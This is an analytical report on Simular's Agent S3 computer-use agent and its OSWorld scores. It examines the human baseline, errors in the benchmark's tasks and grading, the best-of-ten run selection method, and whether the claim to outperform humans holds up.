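# Simular's Agent S3 and the human baseline on OSWorld

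## The OSWorld benchmark and its human baseline

In October 2025, Simular reported that Agent S3, its open-source software for operating a computer with a language model, had completed 69.9% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. People had scored 72.36%. In December, a version that used two models reached 72.6%, just above the human score, according to Simular's paper *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025).

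A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out written instructions by operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes by writing code. It usually combines a language model, which decides what to do, with an agent framework, which is software that sends the model prompts and screenshots and carries out its actions. Agent S3 is a framework, and Simular ran it with OpenAI's GPT-5 to get the 69.9% result. People are interested in such agents partly because they hope to automate office work and partly because the agents could make computers more accessible. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) point out in *OSWorld-Human* that people with disabilities could use a computer by telling it what they want.

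OSWorld came out in April 2024. XLANG Lab, a group at the University of Hong Kong, built it with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, Salesforce and Waterloo. Earlier tests had mostly kept agents inside a browser or a single application, or had compared their actions with a recorded demonstration, which counts only one route to the goal as correct. *OSWorld*, the paper by Xie, Zhang and colleagues that introduced the benchmark, proposed testing agents in real programs on a real operating system and accepting any route. Nine students spent about 1,800 hours writing 369 tasks, many of them based on forum questions, tutorials and how-to videos. The tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and use programs such as the LibreOffice suite, the image editor GIMP, the Thunderbird mail client and the Chrome browser. The agent has to work across several applications in 101 of the tasks.

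### One task from start to finish

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, illustrates OSWorld with a task whose full instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Before the agent starts, a setup file prepares a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside another one, with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress. Many OSWorld tasks start partway through someone's work like this, because that is when people tend to ask for help.

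The agent receives the instruction and a view of the screen, which can be a screenshot, the accessibility tree (a text listing of the buttons, menus and fields on display), or both. It responds with an action, written as a line or two of Python for a library that moves the mouse and presses keys. For the slides, a sensible first action would be to click the second-to-last thumbnail. The machine carries out the click and sends back a new screenshot, and the agent chooses its next action.

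This continues until the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL to mark the task as impossible, or reaches the step limit, the maximum number of actions allowed. Xie and colleagues set the limit at 15, while Simular's results use 100. When XLANG Lab later tested OpenAI's o3 under different limits, the model's score ranged from 9.1% to 23.0%.

A run is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh starting state, also called a "rollout" or "trajectory" in papers. Because a virtual machine can return to a saved snapshot, a research team can repeat the same task as many times as its budget allows.

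After the run ends, a script does any needed cleanup, such as saving the open file, and retrieves the data needed for grading, such as the saved presentation for a slide task or the browser's cookie data for a task about deleting cookies. An evaluation function then compares this data with the result the task's writer expected. OSWorld has 134 such functions, far more than earlier benchmarks had. Most tasks are graded pass or fail, though the scoring rule allows partial credit. The steps in between do not count, so an agent gets the same mark whether it duplicates slides from the menu or with a Python script. In 30 tasks, the user asks for something the software cannot do, and the correct answer is FAIL.

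### How people scored 72.36%

For the human baseline, Xie and colleagues gave every task to college students majoring in computer science. The students had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or applications before. Their median time was 111.94 seconds per task, and a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI suspects that many of these tasks took so long because the students were learning an unfamiliar program such as GIMP. On 100 tasks from WebArena, an older benchmark of website tasks, testers under the same conditions got 88% right with a median time of 35 seconds.

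So the baseline describes capable beginners. Someone who uses LibreOffice spreadsheets all day would presumably do better on the spreadsheet tasks, but OSWorld includes no score for experienced users.

Xie and colleagues, in their account of the human study, give neither the number of students nor the number of attempts at each task. The results themselves allow a fair guess at the second. The paper reports a human success rate for each of five groups of tasks, along with each group's share of the benchmark, and from these one can work back to whole tasks:

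| Group of tasks | Tasks | Solved by people | Human rate | Best agent in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 18 | 75.00% | 20.83% |
| Office (LibreOffice) | 117 | 84 | 71.79% | 3.58% |
| Daily (Chrome, VLC, Thunderbird) | 78 | 55 | 70.51% | 25.64% |
| Professional (VS Code, GIMP) | 49 | 36 | 73.47% | 26.53% |
| Workflow (several applications) | 101 | 74 | 73.27% | 2.97% |
| All | 369 | 267 | 72.36% | 12.24% |

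The human success rate in each of the five task groups matches a whole number of completed tasks to two decimal places, and these add up to 267 of 369, or 72.36%. If two students had attempted each task and the researchers had averaged their results, there would be only about a 1 in 32 chance of all five rates matching whole numbers. The simplest explanation is that the researchers recorded one result per task. If so, and if the tasks are treated as a sample of possible desktop chores, the baseline has a sampling error of about ±4.5 percentage points.

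The best agent at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree, scored 12.24%. Its scores ranged from 3% on tasks spanning several applications to 27% on those in professional programs. The students' scores varied by no more than five points between groups, so the type of software had little to do with why they failed about a quarter of the tasks.

The paper does not analyze the human errors, so their causes are unclear. Epoch AI guesses at a mixture of vague instructions, low motivation and invalid tasks. Lack of ability seems to be a small part of the explanation. For their study of efficiency, Abhyankar and colleagues had two graduate students work out the shortest sequence of actions for each of the 369 tasks. Carrying out those actions by hand produced a passing score on every task. The students had the forum answers and the benchmark's reference files, so this result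 is not a second human baseline. It does show that a person who knows what the grading scripts check for can score well above the 72.36% baseline.

### The 2025 revision

In July 2025, XLANG Lab replaced the benchmark with a repaired version. Its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent about two months working on roughly 300 reported problems. The reports came from companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Simular.

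Some faults arose because websites had changed. Shopping sites had begun to block automated visitors, and a speed-testing site had dropped the export button that one task depended on. Other faults had been there from the start. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which are separated by a blank line. A solver can reasonably double-space the blank line or leave it alone, so the graders should accept both. Another task concerned the background of the code editor VS Code. Its writers had marked it impossible, but agents completed it by installing an extension.

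XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the grading scripts and edited instructions only where necessary, to keep scores comparable. Epoch AI says the same release also changed most of the instructions, and that a further 10% have changed since. Either way, scores from 2024 and late 2025 come from noticeably different tests. With the revision, XLANG Lab also introduced a leaderboard of results that it checks itself, normally by running the agent on the lab's own machines.

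Most agents are now scored on 361 of the 369 tasks. The other eight involve Google Drive, where a change of network address can break the login during setup, and XLANG Lab officially allows teams to leave them out, according to its *OSWorld* page. The human baseline covers all 369 tasks, but this makes little difference. Without the Google Drive tasks, the students' score would be between 71.7% and 74.0%, depending on how many of those eight they had solved.

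Nobody appears to have retested people on the revised tasks. When XLANG Lab announced the revision, it still gave human performance as about 72% "from our original study", and it divided the best agent's new score by that figure to conclude that agents had reached 84.4% of human capability. Two papers from the autumn of 2026, *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues) and *OS-Omni*, also use the 2024 figure as their human reference.

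*Work2Skill* (2026) comes closest to a retest. People recorded themselves doing 286 of the revised tasks, taking 80 seconds per task on average. But the researchers excluded the impossible tasks beforehand and discarded recordings that ended in the wrong state, so the remaining recordings are all successes and can't be used to calculate a success rate.

### Errors in the tasks and in the verdicts

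Epoch AI assessed the quality of the repaired benchmark some time after its July release. One author inspected and classified every task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. The published percentages are based on how often the two agreed and are best treated as approximate, since only two people reviewed the tasks.

Most of the tasks are short. By Abhyankar and colleagues' count, the median task needs six clicks, text entries or key presses, and only about 12% need more than twenty. A typical one is filling the background of an image with green. Agents take more steps, about 30 per task by the estimate in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which presents the lab's later benchmark of much longer tasks.

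Many OSWorld tasks also require little clicking. About 15%, such as force-quitting a frozen program, need only a terminal, the window for typed commands. In a further 30%, such as filling each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, an agent can replace much of the intended mouse work with a script. Epoch AI even saw Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 download and use a spreadsheet library when running in a framework that offered no tool for executing code. This is fine for someone who only wants the spreadsheet fixed, but it means that a higher score may reflect better programming as much as better handling of windows and menus. On the leaderboard, agents that can execute code score considerably higher than those confined to the mouse and keyboard.

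About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, a rate Epoch AI considers normal for AI benchmarks. Some errors cause the grading script to reject correct work, and others cause it to accept incorrect work. One task is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the script also requires a noon pickup time, which the instruction never mentions. Another is to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, but the script accepts any reduction, including one that leaves the cells too small to read. Separately, about 10% of the tasks depend on live websites and can become harder or impossible when a site changes its layout.

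Epoch AI also found that instructions were commonly vague without being outright wrong, but it could not count these cases. Its two authors disagreed over whether "align the first textbox" has a clear meaning when that box belongs to a group. They take the human score to suggest that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks. That limit seems unreliable, since a student can pass a task with a vague instruction by guessing right.

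A later audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), checked verdicts instead of tasks. It covered 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged every run from its actions and screenshots, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. The audit found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In about two thirds of these cases the script had rejected a valid solution, and in the rest the task was broken.

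OSWorld supplied 57 of the runs, all from the revised version. Eight were valid solutions that the script had rejected, and two came from broken tasks, one of which asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. The script's verdict was therefore wrong on 10 of the 57 runs, or 17.5%, although with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 29%. The reviewers also disagreed about which verdicts were wrong. On the 104 runs that all of them reviewed, the share judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer. Dong and colleagues did not examine any passes, so the number of undeserved passes, like the one for the unreadable spreadsheet, is unknown.

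This uncertainty is large for an agent scoring near 70%. If 17.5% of its failures were actually successes, its score would rise by about five points, though correcting undeserved passes would lower it by an amount nobody has measured. A score of 100% would be suspicious, because on some tasks an agent can pass only by giving the answer that a faulty script expects.

The human baseline has the same weakness, because it comes from older grading scripts that the lab has since repaired. Some of the students' 102 failures were probably acceptable work. Many of the repairs made the grading more lenient, so the same students would likely do somewhat better on the revised tasks. A gap of two or three percentage points between an agent and the human baseline is seven to eleven tasks, which is less than the sampling error of the baseline alone.

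## How Agent S3 works and how it chooses among ten runs

Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved 62.6% of OSWorld tasks when run once per task. Simular reached 69.9% by running the agent ten times per task and having a language model pick one of the runs, a method it calls Behavior Best-of-N. According to Simular's *Agent S* documentation, the standard command starts the agent without this method.

### From Agent S to Agent S2.5

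The first version, Agent S, came out in October 2024 (Agashe, Han and colleagues, *Agent S*). It split the work between a manager and a worker, two roles given to a language model through different prompts. The manager turned the user's request into a "How to do X" question, searched the web for an answer, looked up a summary of a similar task in the agent's records, and wrote a list of subtasks. The worker carried these out one action at a time, guided by more detailed notes on similar subtasks. To fill the records before the test, the researchers had the agent practice on model-generated tasks, some of which began from the starting screens of OSWorld tasks.

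With GPT-4o, Agent S solved 20.58% of the 369 tasks, while the same model solved 11.21% in OSWorld's own basic framework. On a sample of only 65 tasks, Agent S's score fell from 26.15% to 16.80% without web search, and to 20.00%, or four fewer tasks, without the manager.

Agent S often planned the right action but clicked in the wrong place. The researchers found at least one such error in about half of the sampled tasks it failed. Grounding is the field's term for turning an instruction like "click the Save button" into a position on the screen.

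In *Agent S2*, Agashe, Wong and colleagues (2025) used specialized tools for grounding. The worker described its target in words, and a model trained on pictures of user interfaces returned the pixel coordinates. For highlighting text, a text-recognition program found the first and last words of the passage. For spreadsheets, another tool wrote values directly into the cells. Simular describes this separation as turning one problem into two relatively simple ones. In a test with a limit of 15 steps, Agent S2 did better with a small grounding model than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that role.

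Agent S2 kept the manager but had it revise the rest of the plan after every subtask, not only after a failure. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its main model, Agent S2 scored 27.0% with a 15-step limit and 34.5% with a 50-step limit. Bad plans had become the most common cause of failure.

Simular released Agent S2.5 in August 2025, calling it "simpler, better, and faster" in its release note. Judging by the settings in that month's *Agent S* documentation, it already had most of Agent S3's parts, but not the coding tool. It scored 54.2% on the revised OSWorld with a limit of 50 steps and 56.0% with 100, so by then a longer limit added little.

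### Why the scores do not form one series

In its announcement, Simular's *Agent S3*, the company presents 20.6%, 48.8% and 69.9% as the scores of three successive versions. The conditions behind them differ a good deal:

| Version | Main model | Step limit | Tasks | Runs per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S | GPT-4o | 15 | Original | 1 | 20.6% |
| Agent S2, as first published | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | Original | 1 | 34.5% |
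| Agent S2, tested again | GPT-5 | 100 | Revised | 1 | 48.8% |
| Agent S3 | GPT-5 | 100 | Revised | 1 | 62.6% |
| Agent S3 with Behavior Best-of-N | GPT-5 | 100 | Revised | 10 | 69.9% |

Agent S2's 48.8% is far above the scores in its own paper because Simular retested it with a newer model. Between the 20.6% and 69.9% results, the company also raised the step limit, moved to the repaired tasks and went from one run to ten. Any of these changes can raise a score without an improvement in the framework. More steps, for instance, give an agent time to recover from mistakes. Agashe and colleagues looked at 29 tasks that Agent S2 failed with 15 steps and solved with 50, and found that it most often succeeded by trying another way to reach or use something on the screen.

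A better comparison keeps GPT-5 fixed and changes only the framework. Simular ran one:

| Framework, with GPT-5 | Tasks solved | Model calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 | 48.8% | 73.6 | 2,367 seconds |
| Agent S2 without the manager | 57.9% | 41.4 | 1,133 seconds |
| Agent S3 | 62.6% | 35.1 | 891 seconds |

Removing the manager accounts for 9.1 of the 13.8 points. The other 4.7 points, or about 17 tasks, came with the remaining changes, chiefly the coding agent. Average time per task fell from 39 minutes to 15, though the students in the human study took a median of under two minutes. Before selection among runs, Agent S3 scored slightly above the 61.4% that Simular reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

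A manager that seemed to help GPT-4o in 2024 lowered GPT-5's score by nine points a year later. Simular attributes the drop to needless overhead from the hierarchy. In Agent S2, the worker had to finish a subtask or give up on it before the manager could change the plan, and a wrong guess about where a program keeps some setting could use up many steps. A stronger model can probably keep track of the whole task without a list. The manager also may never have helped much, since the evidence for it in 2024 was those four tasks.

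### Inside a single run

At each step, Agent S3 gives its main model the user's instruction, the current screenshot and a history of the run so far, and the model chooses the next action. Simular writes this as a policy, π(aₜ | I, oₜ, hₜ), the probability of taking action a at step t given the instruction I, the observation o (the screenshot) and the history h. The model gets no list of subtasks, so it can change its whole approach at any step.

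The agent still describes each action in words, and a grounding model turns the description into coordinates. Simular recommends UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model from ByteDance, for this. By default, the agent keeps at most eight screenshots in its history. It also has a reflection step, in which a model given a separate prompt reviews the run and reports whether it is off course, on course or finished. In its reflection, the model can point out that the agent keeps repeating an action, but Simular's instructions forbid it to suggest a specific alternative.

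Adding the coding agent reversed a 2024 decision by Agashe and colleagues not to let their agent run arbitrary code. They argued that running code was less safe and less precise, because a block of code can bundle several actions and the agent then gets no feedback on the individual actions. Agent S3 allows code but has the main model check the result.

Suppose the user wants each blank cell in a spreadsheet filled with the value above it. The main model can pass this task to the coding agent, which can take up to 20 steps of its own. At each step, the coding agent writes a short program in Python or Bash (the command language of the Linux terminal), runs it on the virtual machine, and gets back the printed output and any error messages. Simular tells it to work in small pieces by finding the file, reading it, changing it, and then checking the change. The session ends when the coding agent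 reports success, gives up, or runs out of steps.

A model given another prompt then writes a summary of what the code did and a checklist for verifying it, such as opening the file and confirming that it has twelve new rows. The main model receives both, along with the full record of the session and a new screenshot. Its instructions are never to trust the coding agent's output alone. Before declaring the task done, it has to close and reopen the program and look at the result, because an open window may still show the old version of the file. If something is wrong, it can finish the job with the mouse and keyboard.

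The code has all of a user's permissions when it runs on their own computer, so Simular leaves the coding agent off by default and warns people to enable it only in environments they trust.

### Choosing one run out of ten

Simular developed Behavior Best-of-N because its agents were inconsistent. The same agent might complete a task once and fail it the next time, after a stray click, a slow response or an unexpected pop-up. Several runs give the agent more chances to succeed, but the system then has to pick out a good run.

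Agent S3 starts with ten runs of a task, each from an identical copy of the virtual machine. The runs share no information and can happen at the same time. This became much more practical with OSWorld's 2025 revision, when XLANG moved the benchmark to Amazon's cloud and cut evaluation time from over ten hours to minutes.

Ten runs of up to 100 steps can produce a thousand screenshots, most of them with little bearing on whether the task succeeded, so a language model condenses each run into a behavior narrative. For every action, this model receives the action's code and the screenshots from before and after it. Simular's software marks where the pointer went, with a red circle for a click, a blue circle for a movement and a green line for a drag. It also supplies an enlarged crop of the area around the pointer to make small changes easier to see.

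The model then generates a description of what the action changed. Its instructions are never to assume that an action worked without clear evidence in the screenshots. In the slide-duplication task, one description might be that a click selected the last thumbnail, and the next that a copy of the slide appeared below it. The narrative consists of these descriptions in order, plus the first and last screenshots of the run.

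The judge, also a language model, receives the user's request and all ten narratives. It answers a single multiple-choice question about which run best completed the request, and it must cite the narratives in its reasoning. OSWorld then grades the chosen run as the agent's result in the usual way. The judge cannot combine or repair runs, so if all ten fail, the agent fails the task.

Simular also gives the judge rules. A good run should use a program's built-in features rather than "hacky methods", leave the desktop tidy, and preserve a spreadsheet's layout. It should close Chrome's settings tab so that changes take effect. If no run satisfies the request, the judge should prefer one in which the agent declared the task impossible. Some of these rules are so specific that they probably came from studying failures on the benchmark.

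The method does help on other benchmarks. With three runs per task, Simular raised Agent S3's score from 50.2% to 56.6% on WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows, and from 68.1% to 71.6% on AndroidWorld, which tests agents on phone apps.

GTA1, a 2025 agent from another research group, chooses between actions within a single run. At each step its main model proposes several, and a judge picks the one to carry out. This needs only one machine, and a good judge can prevent a bad click. But the judge has to predict where each action will lead, and the agent never sees how the rejected options would have turned out. With Behavior Best-of-N, one run might use code and another the menus, and the judge compares what each did to the file. Simular lists GTA1 with GPT-5 at 63.4%, close to Agent S3's score with a single run and well below its score with ten. The two frameworks differ in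 other ways, so this is only a rough comparison of the selection methods.

### Tests of the selection method

Simular tested the narratives on ten runs per task by GPT-5 Mini, a smaller and weaker model than GPT-5. The selected runs solved 60.2% of the tasks when the judge received behavior narratives, 56.8% when it received a separate caption for each screenshot, and 56.0% when it received only the screenshots. The difference between narratives and captions is about 12 tasks.

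A narrative records changes, which a caption can miss. For example, a caption for a spreadsheet with a menu open reads much the same whether or not the last click did anything. Captions also turn screenshots into text, so that conversion was apparently not what helped.

Comparing the runs with each other also seems to matter. Simular adapted WebJudge, an existing method for evaluating web agents, to rate each run alone and pick the highest-rated one. On GPT-5 Mini's runs, this method did only slightly better than the average run. Its score leveled off at around four runs per task and dropped at around ten, while Behavior Best-of-N gained more from the extra runs.

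Rating runs one at a time probably works poorly because many failed runs look finished at the end. If the user wanted some rows hidden and the agent deleted them, the final spreadsheet may look fine until the judge compares it with a run that hid them.

Simular also tried a knockout, in which the judge compares two runs, keeps the better one and compares it with the next. For ten runs, this takes nine calls to the judge and 18 narratives to read, instead of one call and 10 narratives for a single question about all the runs. With four runs per task, the knockout scored 63.7% and the single question 68.0%. With five, the scores were 66.0% and 66.9%. The gap varies too much to show that the single question chooses better, but it did at least as well with fewer calls and less reading.

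Making the judge cite the narratives raised the score with ten GPT-5 runs from 69.0% to 69.9%. The difference is about three tasks and could easily be chance.

### How the judge goes wrong

Simular reviewed by hand the cases where the judge appeared to have picked a failed run over a successful one, and concluded that 12 were real mistakes. In eight of them, the narrative was wrong. For example, one user had asked for help "enhancing the color vibrancy of my photo". An action set the vibrancy to −17.0, but the model that wrote the narrative missed the minus sign and recorded a change to 17.0, so the judge compared the runs using the opposite of the actual change. The enlarged crop did little to prevent errors of this kind.

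The other four mistakes involved the handoff between the coding agent and the main model. One task was to hide the spreadsheet rows containing "N/A". In the better of two runs, the coding agent made the change, and the main model checked it on the screen and finished. In the other, the main model failed to verify the coding agent's change, decided that the code had not worked, and started doing the task by hand, which can overwrite work that was already correct.

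The judge picked the run with the unnecessary manual work, which had a longer, reasonable-sounding account of actions in the spreadsheet program. The better run produced very little text because a whole coding session counts as one action in the narrative, however many programs the coding agent ran. This bias toward longer accounts works against the coding agent, which can do in one step what would otherwise take dozens of clicks. Giving the judge the coding agent's summary might help, but the judge would then have to rely on the agent's own account of its work.

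## What a best-of-ten score measures, and whether it compares with the human one

Even with a judge that makes such mistakes, choosing among ten GPT-5 runs raised Agent S3's score from 62.6% to 69.9%. The 62.6% is an average over ten passes through the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

In December 2025, Simular added a second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With one run per task, Opus solved an average of 66.0% of tasks over five passes. When the judge picked from five GPT-5 runs and five Opus runs per task, the score was 72.6%. All four scores appear in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results table. Among entries above 50%, only the two ten-run scores are labeled "multi-rollout". Each comes from a single evaluation, so nobody knows how much it would vary if Simular repeated the whole procedure.

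### Four ways to score ten runs

Suppose an agent tries the slide-duplication task ten times and succeeds six times. Its single-run success rate is 60%. Its Pass@10 is 100%, because Pass@N requires at least one of N runs to succeed. It scores 0% on the strictest measure, which requires all ten runs to succeed. When the judge selects one run, the score is 100% if it picks one of the six successful runs and 0% if it picks one of the four failed ones.

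Let pᵢ be the probability that one run solves task i. The single-run rate is the average of pᵢ over all tasks. The expected Pass@N is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ, and the expected rate of succeeding every time is the average of pᵢᴺ. The selected score has no such formula, but for any given set of runs it lies between the share of tasks solved every time and the share solved at least once. A judge that picked at random would on average get the single-run rate, and a perfect judge would get Pass@N.

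Simular's judge picks one of the ten runs for each task without access to the grading scripts, and its wrong choices lower the 69.9% score. Pass@10 instead counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs is correct. Achieving that score in practice would require already knowing which run was correct.

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* gives enough figures to estimate pass@10. Of the 361 tasks, 159 had at least one successful and one failed run, and the judge picked a successful run on 78.4% of these, or about 125 tasks. The overall score of 69.9% is about 252 tasks, so the other 127 or 128 successes must be tasks where all ten runs passed and any choice would have been a success.

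| Outcome of ten GPT-5 runs | Tasks (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten succeeded | 128 | 35% |
| Some succeeded and some failed | 159 | 44% |
| All ten failed | 74 | 21% |

These figures treat every task as pass or fail, so partial credit could shift them by a few tasks. They give a Pass@10 of about 79%, which is consistent with the 74.7% Simular reports for Pass@4.

The agent's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It solved about a third of the tasks in all ten runs and about a fifth (74 tasks) in none. If it had a 62.6% chance on every task, it would solve almost every task at least once and fewer than 1% in all ten runs. More runs may solve a few of the 74 tasks, but a better judge would not help with any of them.

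The ceiling was about 17 points above the average run, and selection gained 7.3 of those points, or 43%. The judge's accuracy was 78.4%, compared with about 62% for picking at random, which would have done that well because most runs on the mixed tasks succeeded.

### Mixing models

Runs by different models tend to fail on different tasks, which raises the ceiling. Simular tested 11 combinations with four runs per task, divided equally among the models:

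| Models | Score after selection | Pass@4 | Points lost in selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 + Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 79.1% | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.5 + Gemini 3 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 7.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 4.6 |
| All four models | 68.4% | 80.5% | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 67.7% | 74.3% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 + Gemini 3 | 67.3% | 78.5% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% | 8.2 |
| Opus 4.5 + GPT-5 Mini | 66.0% | 75.6% | 9.6 |
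| Gemini 3 + GPT-5 Mini | 65.1% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 + GPT-5 Mini | 64.9% | 74.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 57.0% | 68.2% | 11.2 |

Four runs split between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 solved about as many tasks at least once as ten runs of GPT-5 alone. But a successful run only raises the score if the judge picks it. Using all four models gave the highest Pass@4, the share of tasks solved at least once in four runs, but a lower score than using Opus 4.5 alone.

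Simular increased the number of runs from four to ten for the best pair, with Opus writing the narratives and GPT-5 choosing among them. The score rose from 71.6% to 72.6%, a gain of about four tasks.

### What the extra runs cost

One run of Agent S3 with GPT-5 cost $0.72 on average, according to the paper's appendix, and writing and judging the narratives cost about a fifth as much as the runs. If that ratio holds for a set of ten, best-of-ten costs about $8.60 per task, or about $3,100 for the benchmark, compared with about $260 for a single pass. The selected runs solved about 26 more tasks than an average pass, so each additional success cost roughly $110.

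The full evaluation took 17 hours and 33 minutes. The runs took nearly 16 of those hours, and Simular spread them over four host servers that could each manage 40 virtual machines at once. The narratives took another 79 minutes and the judging took 20 minutes.

Simular also compared ways of using a fixed number of steps. With a small total, a single agent did best, because dividing the steps among several runs left each with too few to finish the task. With 200 steps in total, four runs of 50 steps beat a single agent by 4.25 points. The largest gain, 6.38 points, came with ten runs and 1,000 steps.

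In Agent S3, two weaker models scored lower with a choice among ten runs than GPT-5 did in a single run. Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, averaged 33.3%. Choosing among ten of its runs raised this to 40.9% when Qwen also wrote the narratives and judged them, and to 51.5% when GPT-5 did both. A single GPT-5 run still scored 11 points higher. GPT-5 Mini reached 60.2% when one of its ten runs was chosen, which was also below a single GPT-5 run.

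### Did the agent outperform people?

Simular (2025) announced the December result under the headline "Simular's Agent S Outperforms Humans on OSWorld Benchmark". The argument is that the agent delivers one result per task, as a person does, and the same benchmark grades both. The agent scored 72.6% and people scored 72.36%, so by this argument the agent now operates a computer at least as well as people do. The October claim of near-human performance used the same reasoning with a gap of about 2.5 points. Each step of the argument has problems, though some matter much more than others.

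The students in the human study apparently had one recorded result per task, while the agent had ten fresh starts and a judge to pick the best outcome. Students given the same advantages would presumably have scored higher too.

One defense of the best-of-ten score is that a user only cares about the result they receive. The judge isn't told the right answer, so the other nine runs can count as part of the agent's work, like drafts a writer throws away. This seems right as a defense of the score, but it is less convincing as a description of ordinary computer use, because the method needs a separate copy of the computer for each run.

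Simular acknowledges that parallel runs on someone's live desktop could interfere with one another. Separate virtual machines do not fully solve this when the runs share an email account or a shopping cart. If the task is to send an invitation, ten runs could send ten invitations before the judge chooses a run. For such tasks, the relevant scores are the single-run ones, 62.6% and 66.0%, about ten and six points below the human baseline.

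Agent S3 ran 361 revised tasks, while the students did the original 369. Simular had no newer baseline to use, but the margin is so small that the difference in tasks could account for it. A score of 72.6% on 361 tasks is about 262 successes. The students solved 267 of 369, including an unknown number of the eight Google Drive tasks that the agent skipped. The agent was ahead on the shared tasks only if the students had solved at least six of those eight. If they solved five, the two tied. This comparison also leaves out the repaired grading scripts, which would probably have raised the students' score.

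Agent S3's 72.6% and the human score of 72.36% differ by less than one task. If the 361 tasks are treated as a sample of possible desktop chores, the agent's score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of nearly five points either way. The human score is about as uncertain. Comparing the agent and the students task by task could give a more precise estimate of the difference, but Simular compares only the totals.

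The score also varies with the runs and the judge. The paper gives two scores for choosing among four GPT-5 runs, 66.5% in the test of model combinations and 68.0% in a test of judging methods. That 1.5-point difference is about six times Agent S3's margin over the human baseline.

Simular chose its pair of models by their score on the same tasks it then used for the headline result. The best of 11 scores is likely to be partly due to luck. The effect is probably small, because pairing two strong models from different companies is sensible anyway and the second-best pair scored only a point lower, but even a small effect could erase a lead of 0.24 points. Choosing the pair on half the tasks and reporting its score on the other half would have avoided the problem.

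The judge's rules raise a similar concern because Simular does not explain where they came from. One rule requires the agent to apply every relevant filter on a website, even if the right items already appear in the final state. A sensible user might want some of this, but it also resembles what a grading script would check, and the students had no such list of rules. In the method's favor, rules about spreadsheets and Chrome can explain little of its gain on AndroidWorld. Simular does not report the method's OSWorld score when the judge works without the rules.

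**Errors in grading.** Simular also reports a higher score for the October system. The grading scripts marked the judge's choice wrong on about 35 of the 159 mixed tasks, but Simular reviewed the results by hand and found only 12 real mistakes. Correcting the grading raised the judge's accuracy on the mixed tasks from 78.4% to 92.8% and the overall score from 69.9% to 76.3%, well above the human baseline.

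The correction overturns about 23 of the agent's 109 failures, or 21%, which is plausible given that Dong and colleagues found wrong verdicts in 17.5% of the OSWorld failures they audited. But Simular checked only cases where a correction could raise the score. It did not look for undeserved passes among the agent's 252 successes, and it left out the 74 tasks where every run had failed, some of which may also have been graded wrongly.

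The human score had no such correction. If 21% of the students' 102 failures were also acceptable work, their score would rise to about 78%. This estimate is rough, since the students' errors may have been of a different kind, but it shows that a corrected 76.3% can't fairly be compared with an uncorrected 72.36%.

In its announcement, Simular described the agent as operating computers with "human-like reliability", but a success rate cannot show this. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and one that has a 70% chance on each task get the same score, but a user can learn which tasks to trust the first one with. Agent S3 with GPT-5 succeeded in all ten runs on only about 35% of the tasks.

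That figure is limited evidence against Simular because it describes single GPT-5 runs. The selected results are probably more consistent, since the judge can often discard an unlucky run, but measuring their consistency would mean repeating the whole ten-run procedure many times. There is also no human figure to compare it with. A student who has worked out how to duplicate a slide could probably do it again the next day, but Xie and colleagues did not measure that.

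Simular later described the gap in similar terms. In *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026), which presents a newer agent, the company still says that Agent S reached human-level performance on the original OSWorld. But it lists human-level speed, cost and reliability as goals "to be achieved", and says that real work needs "consistent success every time, even on the hundredth run".

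With ten attempts per task, each on a fresh copy of the computer, and a model to choose among the results, Agent S3 had about the same success rate on OSWorld as computer science students seeing the tasks for the first time. The scores are too close to show which did better. With one attempt per task, the agent still scored lower than the students.

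## What the result implied for computer-use agents

Agents that made only one attempt per task passed the students' score eleven weeks after Simular's December result. On February 25, 2026, Lenovo's HIPPO Agent scored 74.5% on OSWorld, according to Yutori's copy of the official leaderboard.

### Did human-level scores require many runs?

Choosing among runs raises scores on other benchmarks as well as OSWorld. With three runs per task instead of one, Agent S3 solved about ten more of the 154 tasks in WindowsAgentArena and about four more of the 116 in AndroidWorld. The Windows gain seems fairly reliable, because *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* reports a similar one with a 50-step limit, from 49.0% to 54.1%. The Android gain could easily be due to chance.

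But better frameworks and models raised scores by more. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0% in single runs of Agent S3. Switching the framework to HIPPO added 8.5 points, while Simular gained 6.6 points by adding GPT-5 and choosing among ten runs. Another framework, *StateAct*, has the agent look at a program's internal state before its screen. It raised a 31-billion-parameter model's score on AndroidWorld from 68.1% to 84.1%.

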